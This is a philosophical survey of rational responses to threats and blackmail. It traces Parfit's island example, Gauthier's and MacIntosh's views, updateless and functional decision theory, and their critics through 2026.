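Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats. Someone who makes a threat hopes that he won't have to carry it out, and if the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. Carrying it out is therefore irrational by Gauthier's test, and a rational person, knowing that he would not do so, can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence more than once, and he now withdrew the defence. He had held that a person should carry out a failed threat if making it had been a good bet, which is close to what decision theorists later called updateless choice. But he came to think that carrying it out would disregard what the person learns when the threat fails, which is that making it was not to his advantage after all.

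The test also rules out some useful assurances. In Gauthier's example, a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. Promising to return help is therefore worth making, since its expected value is 6.4. But if he is unlucky, he will do worse by keeping the promise than if he had never made it, so under the test he should break it. The only promise he can make is to help if he is lucky. This promise is worth 8 to the neighbour, who gets 10 if the farmer helps and 0 if he doesn't. The neighbour can get 9 by working alone, so he refuses.

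Gauthier's solution was to let people commit themselves to policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating on one occasion may cost the firm more than it could gain, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. If so, on Gauthier's view, it is rational to retaliate. The policy can't include what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out, because the loss would be greater than everything gained from the policy.

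The owner's bomb is an apocalyptic threat. If we consider only his demand for the coconut, he would plainly have done better to say nothing. His whole policy of making threats also got him years of work from his slave, but these are unlikely to be worth more to him than the rest of his life. So it is irrational for him to set off the bomb. If he deliberated as Gauthier recommends, he could not sincerely have threatened to do so, and because he is transparent, he could never have enslaved anyone.

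By Gauthier's test, whether the other man should refuse depends on how much he has already gained by ignoring threats. Suppose that a year of slavery is worth 1 to him and a year of freedom 10, and that if he had never become a threat-ignorer he would have lived another thirty years as a slave, for a total of 30. If he refuses to hand over the coconut after two years of freedom, he dies with 20, so he should hand it over. If he refuses after four years, he dies with 40, so he should refuse. But he has already had those years of freedom whatever he does now, and it is hard to see why they should make it rational to give up the rest of his life.

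In fact, he would never become free this way. On the first day he has gained nothing yet, so he would give in to a threat, and the owner would see this and make one. Gauthier admits that a rational person can't make some useful commitments, and concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that a life will go best judged from every point in time.

Parfit's objection to (B) also seems to apply to the new test. If ignoring threats once saved the man's life, he does better by refusing and dying now than if he had never become a threat-ignorer, so under the test he should refuse even with the rescuers on the beach. Gauthier says in a footnote that people may reasonably change their minds when the situation is significantly different from what they had anticipated, and the rescuers' arrival might count as such a difference. But this would not help Gauthier if the man had expected them to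 come one day. Parfit did not make this argument himself. *Bombs and Coconuts* appeared in 2001, but Parfit had finished it in 1994 as a response to Gauthier's essay for *Reading Parfit*, and he says he regrets not taking Gauthier's most recent work into account.

### MacIntosh's objection

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that both Gauthier's earlier theory and his 1994 theory count as rational only the acts that the ordinary theory does. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer gains nothing more from intending to help in return, and his most advantageous intention is now not to help. If advantageous intentions make acts rational, he should form this one and act on it. The neighbour can foresee this, so he won't help. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, had developed the same objection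 for nuclear deterrence, following Mark Vorobej, who pointed out that it is best to be disposed to retaliate before an attack but not after one.

The objection succeeds against (C), and is much the same as Parfit's own argument about promises. It is weaker against the 1994 test, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. The neighbour's help does not make that comparison less favourable, and the test excludes a new intention that is incompatible with the assurance. In correspondence, Gauthier gave a related reply, that someone whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. The farmer still has the same aim, and he can see that breaking his word would now serve it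 better. So MacIntosh has not shown that the 1994 test gives the same answers as the ordinary theory, but Gauthier still needs to explain why someone with this aim should go on following the test when it no longer helps him.

MacIntosh's own solution is that a rational person's desires would change. The farmer would come to care more about keeping his word than about his original goals, so he would be doing what he most wanted when he returned the help. This may work if rationality consists in satisfying one's present desires. It does not work for S because, as Darwall had noted, cooperating is rational according to S only if it is likely to make one's life go best over time, however strongly one now prefers to cooperate. On most views about what makes a life go well, a man who had come to prefer death to giving up a coconut would still make his life worse by refusing.

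MacIntosh also argues that the 1994 theory is inconsistent. Someone who can't decide to make a useful threat might arrange to be brainwashed into making it. The theory recommends this because it would benefit him, but MacIntosh thinks the theory must also forbid it, because it would give the person an intention that is irrational under the theory. Gauthier could avoid the contradiction by judging the two separately, as Lewis did, and saying that it is rational to arrange the brainwashing but irrational to have the intention. He would then agree with Parfit that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

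## Decision theories that refuse blackmail (2009 to 2026)

Gauthier eventually gave up the view that a person should carry out a failed threat because making it had been a good bet. Since 2009 a group of writers, mostly outside universities, have defended a similar view. They hold that a rational person refuses to give in to blackmail even after receiving the threat, and even when refusing is certain to leave that person worse off, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats.

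### Three theories of choice

Their usual rival is causal decision theory (CDT). According to Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), someone who follows CDT weighs an option by imagining that her act and its effects change while everything else stays fixed, including any predictions others have already made about her. Once she has seen a threat, she considers only situations in which she has received it. If she cares only about how well her own life goes, she will act as S requires.

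Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on the internet forum LessWrong. Dai asked readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which receives an input containing all its memories and observations and has to return an output. Dai proposed that the algorithm should work out what would follow from returning each possible output on that input, wherever it or an equivalent algorithm runs. It should then return the output with the best expected result, without first using the input to revise its probabilities.

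Dai's example is Counterfactual Mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads. Someone who follows CDT keeps the $100, since paying now gains them nothing. But before the toss, being someone who pays was worth $4,950 on average, so UDT implies that you should pay.

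Later versions of UDT choose a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the value of a policy f as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E). The sum runs over possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how good that history is. The agent finds the best policy without looking at any input, then does what that policy prescribes for the input it receives.

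Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) calls a generalisation of Dai's theory. Someone who follows FDT imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer, and imagines everything that depends on that answer changing too, including accurate predictions of it. CDT selects the act a that maximises E(V | do(act = a), observation = x), where V is value and "do" means setting something by hand and altering only what depends on it. FDT selects the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)), in notation that omits the agent's model of the world. The observation x limits which situations count in CDT, but in FDT it is only the procedure's input. FDT also extends Parfit's exception, for changes that everyone else would copy, to people who merely reason alike.

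Dai's post does not mention Parfit. Yudkowsky and Soares cite *Reasons and Persons*, but only for the driver stranded in the desert, and they list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the forerunners of FDT. Neither text discusses threat-ignorers, though both lead to Parfit's reasoning about them.

### A blackmailer who predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. This is a threat in Parfit's sense, and the program makes it as credible as if she were a threat-fulfiller. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Someone who follows CDT is a good target, because he will pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million. Someone who follows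 FDT refuses, so he is threatened only if the blackmailer wrongly predicts that he will pay.

Suppose that a blackmailer's predictions are 99% accurate and that he threatens only people he predicts will pay. The victim loses 10 if he pays and 100 if the blackmailer carries out the threat.

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Loss if threatened | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | 10 | 9.9 |
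| Refuse | 1% | 100 | 1 |

Refusing is better on average, but not if the harm exceeds 990, because 1% of 990 is 9.9. So these theories can recommend giving in. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the victim should pay if the blackmailer would mistakenly threaten more than one refuser in a thousand.

This is Parfit's reasoning for becoming a threat-ignorer, which he considers worthwhile if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Here p is the 1% chance of a mistaken threat, G is the 10 saved by not paying, and L is the amount by which the harm exceeds 10. The threshold for the harm is 1,000 instead of 990 because Parfit assumes that someone who gives in will certainly face the threat, while this blackmailer overlooks one payer in a hundred.

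Parfit used the calculation to judge whether to acquire the disposition. Once the threat has been made, he would compare 10 with 100 and say that it is irrational to refuse. Under UDT and FDT, the same calculation determines whether the refusal itself is rational. The victim doesn't have to prepare by changing his dispositions or hiring a hypnotist, since he is supposed to refuse because he reasons well.

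Parfit's case against (G2) does not refute this view, because defenders of UDT and FDT, like Gauthier in 1994, propose a different standard for acts. They do not argue that an act is rational because it is useful to believe so. But they must reject Parfit's direct judgement that it is irrational to die for a coconut, at least in the cases where their theories require doing so.

### The threat made by mistake

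Whether an updateless agent would die for the coconut depends on what he can observe. The owner of the bomb had forgotten that the other man ignored threats, so he would have made this one whatever the man's policy was. If the man can recognise such a lapse and the owner can't fake one, the man can adopt a policy of refusing deliberate threats and giving in to forgetful ones. This policy doesn't encourage deliberate threats, so he can hand over the coconut and live. If he can't tell the two apart, or if the owner can fake a lapse, the same policy would return him to slavery. He then has to treat all threats alike, and if lapses are rare enough, his best policy is to refuse them all, even though he dies in this case.

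In Parfit's story both men are transparent, so the owner could hardly pretend to have forgotten. But he might make himself forgetful, just as the father in the robbery story made himself irrational. If threats made out of forgetfulness worked, the owner could get his slave back by taking a drug that wiped his memory every morning. The other man could therefore safely give in to such a threat only if the owner had not arranged to forget.

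The later version of the story, in which rescuers have landed, is easier for these theories. The man can have a policy of giving up one coconut, and nothing more, once rescue has come. Even if the owner exploits this, the man loses only a coconut. If the rest of his life is worth a million coconuts to him, this policy is better than refusing unless the chance of a mistaken threat is below one in a million.

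Parfit assumed that no qualified disposition would have been as good. If that is right and lapses are rare enough, UDT implies that the man should refuse, even though he knows that refusing will kill him and benefit nobody. Parfit's disagreement with these theories is about such cases.

### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) explains why he was unconvinced by Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed for a philosophy journal. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you by revealing something you have done unless you pay $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. You might not have been threatened if you had been someone who refuses, but you already have been, so avoiding the threat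 is no longer an option.

He grants that this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead from results, claiming that people who follow FDT get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that among people who have received the threat, those who follow CDT do much better. He adds that those who follow FDT do better over a lifetime only if they receive fewer threats and nobody punishes people for following FDT.

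Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such punishment as unfair. They claim only that FDT does best when the outcome depends on what a person does and not on how he decides, though they admit that they can't define this class of problems precisely. They also object that someone who follows CDT would pay to bind himself to refuse future blackmail, so by CDT's own standard he should not keep deciding by CDT. They prefer to call a way of deciding rational only if the best theory would recommend keeping it. In defending S, Parfit had denied that a theory has to pass this test.

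Schwarz gives another case in which people who follow FDT do worse. Someone knows that having children would make him miserable, but thinks that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT implies that he should have children, though he already exists and will only suffer for it. Parfit had made much the same objection to Gauthier when he imagined a man who must ignore a threat and die because ignoring threats had once saved his life.

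Schwarz would rather get the benefits of refusing by changing what people want. A proud or vengeful person who would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit can follow CDT and still refuse, so blackmailers will avoid him. This resembles MacIntosh's solution for the farmers, and it is limited as a defence of S for the same reason, which is that getting what one prefers may not make one's life go better.

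### Judging the act or the policy

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that if you are certain what each of your options will lead to, you should choose the one with the best result. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The first contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the second is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the first box because she expected you to pay for the second. Functional decision theory implies that you should take the first box, because people who would take it even with a bomb inside almost always find no bomb and save $100.

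MacAskill prefers Global CDT, which judges acts, characters, rules and anything else separately by their expected effects. On this view, it can be best to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail, even though the best act, once the threat is made, is to pay. This is very close to Parfit's verdict on the island. MacAskill objects to the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that the same act is both rational and irrational. But Parfit did not use the phrase that way, and he and MacAskill agree about such acts.

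Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, says that UDT judges success by a clear standard, scoring policies by the probabilities that held before anyone knew the outcome. In his view, a full description of a threat must include how people come to receive it, and refusing then has the better odds. He compares the objection that the refuser is now certain to lose to a gambler's complaint, after losing a very good bet, that the bet was irrational.

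Parfit agreed that becoming a threat-ignorer was a good gamble even though the man lost. But the comparison helps less than it seems to, because a gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, while the man with the coconut still can. Saying that he should act as if he couldn't assumes that the earlier probabilities still govern his choice, which MacAskill and Parfit deny.

MacAskill also suggests that scoring policies by earlier probabilities would mean ignoring evidence. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus, would still have to choose avocado. Demski convincingly replies that the policy of eating whichever sandwich one turns out to like also scores best by the earlier probabilities. UDT departs from ordinary reasoning only when how one would respond to evidence affects whether one gets that evidence, or what happens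 if one doesn't.

Another of MacAskill's objections is harder to answer. FDT requires a distinction between predictions that depend on a person's decision procedure and those that merely correlate with what he does. If a predictor goes by whether someone is Scottish or English, for example, FDT seems to give the same advice as CDT. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. Demski accepts that nobody yet knows how to reason properly about a procedure giving an answer it doesn't give, but thinks rival theories will eventually face the same problem. On the island, the owner reads the other man's disposition from his face and voice, so FDT supports ignoring threats there only if what the owner reads depends on how the man decides.

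UDT also fits poorly with one kind of self-interest. If a predictor simulates people in detail, someone facing a choice may not know whether he is the real person or the simulation. If he cares only about himself, whichever of the two he is, he may want to do what is best for the real person, because nothing he does matters to him if he is the simulation. Dai points out in the discussion of MacAskill's critique that UDT can't represent this preference, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The island has no simulations, so an updateless islander can rank histories by how well his own life goes.

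### When the threatener commits too

So far the blackmailer has adapted to his victims. Suppose instead that he resolves to threaten everyone and to carry out every threat, whatever he predicts. Refusing no longer deters him, and in the illustration a victim who refuses loses 100 every time instead of 10. But if he made this resolution because he expected his victims to adapt to it, they would have done better with a settled policy of refusing even blackmailers like him. Each side wants to fix its own policy and leave the other to adjust. In this commitment race, both sides may commit in haste, and the threats are then carried out. Parfit's threat-fulfilling threat-ignorers face disaster only through mistakes, but here each side's own reasoning might lead to it.

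Being updateless does not settle which side should adjust. Both sides can claim to be following the policy that looked best before anything happened, and each may be trying to predict the other's reasoning before finishing its own. Dai later listed commitment races among the unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Another problem on the list is that if a few CDT followers can hide among many UDT followers, and they meet at random in prisoner's dilemmas, the CDT followers do better, like Parfit's people who only look trustworthy.

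It is also hard to say what should count as a threat. When Gauthier's farmer says he will let the lane go to ruin unless his neighbour helps maintain it, he thinks he is deterring a free-rider, but the neighbour may think he is being blackmailed. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010) considers the idea that a blackmailer makes both of his victim's options worse than some default, while a trader offers something better than the default. Without a default, not blowing up someone's car could count as a gift. But by the time the victim has to choose, the default is no longer available, and the payoffs of the remaining options do not reveal what it was.

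A reader of the post adds that if people refuse only threats, a blackmailer has a reason to become sadistic. Once he enjoys doing the harm, his threats become what Parfit calls warnings, which a threat-ignorer need not ignore. The reader answers that people can refuse these too, because the blackmailer would not have changed his desires unless he had expected people to give in.

A more recent proposal is to give in to threats often, but not so often that the threatener gains by threatening. Its example is a game of chicken. If neither driver swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average gain of 2. Suppose that one driver instead commits to driving straight on. The other should then swerve 97% of the time. The first driver gains an average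 of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, so he would have done better to accept the coin toss. The other loses 3.97 on average, much less than the 100 he would lose by never giving in.

This policy would nearly always save the man on the island. If the owner values his own life at a million coconuts, refusing two in every million demands for a coconut is enough to make them unprofitable. Larger demands call for more frequent refusals. If the owner values a year of the man's labour at a twentieth of his own life, the man has to refuse slightly more than one demand in 21. So the man would almost certainly hand over the coconut when the owner forgot himself, and he could still be free. But he needs to know how much the owner stands to gain and lose, and the owner has to see that he really will refuse when chance requires it. In the rare cases when it does, the man again has to decide whether to die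 for a coconut.

### The dispute in 2026

In June 2026 the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog restated the case against FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The blogger repeats MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections and claims that no academic decision theorist accepts the theory, not even Levinstein, who co-wrote one of its main statements. In a new example, a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he thinks will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no further benefit. FDT implies that those who wake should later cut off the leg, although doing so can't affect whether they were woken.

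On blackmail, the essay accepts that it is better to be disposed to refuse, but denies that this makes refusing rational. Like Parfit, it distinguishes beneficial dispositions from rational ones, and it argues that the claim that FDT makes people better off assumes the two are the same. One reader replied that the essay was too quick to dismiss FDT as empty, because philosophers of mind already have accounts of when two physical systems carry out the same computation. Those accounts may help answer the charge that FDT is indeterminate, but they do not show that the man who wakes up should cut off his leg.

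In July a defender of FDT suggested a way to keep its advice without calling the acts it recommends rational. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance to refuse blackmail. The proposal, named commitment theory, is that a person should therefore make one general commitment now, always to do what it would have been good to have bound himself to do. If he is threatened anyway, he refuses out of loyalty to that commitment, and can admit that refusing is irrational.

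This is nearly Parfit's own position, and the proposal lists his rational irrationality among similar ideas. Its objection to them is that dispositions formed in advance will miss unforeseen situations, whereas its own general commitment covers them all. The objection has little force against a threat-ignorer, who already ignores every threat, but it matters for problems like Counterfactual Mugging, which few people would think to prepare for.

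The proposal also assumes that people can commit themselves just by resolving to, as someone might decide at night to get up early. Parfit's stranded driver could not do this, and Parfit thought that people might need hypnosis and a new belief about what is rational. Under commitment theory, they would have to commit themselves without that belief, and its author concedes that nobody knows whether a person could keep the commitment when doing so would mean his death.
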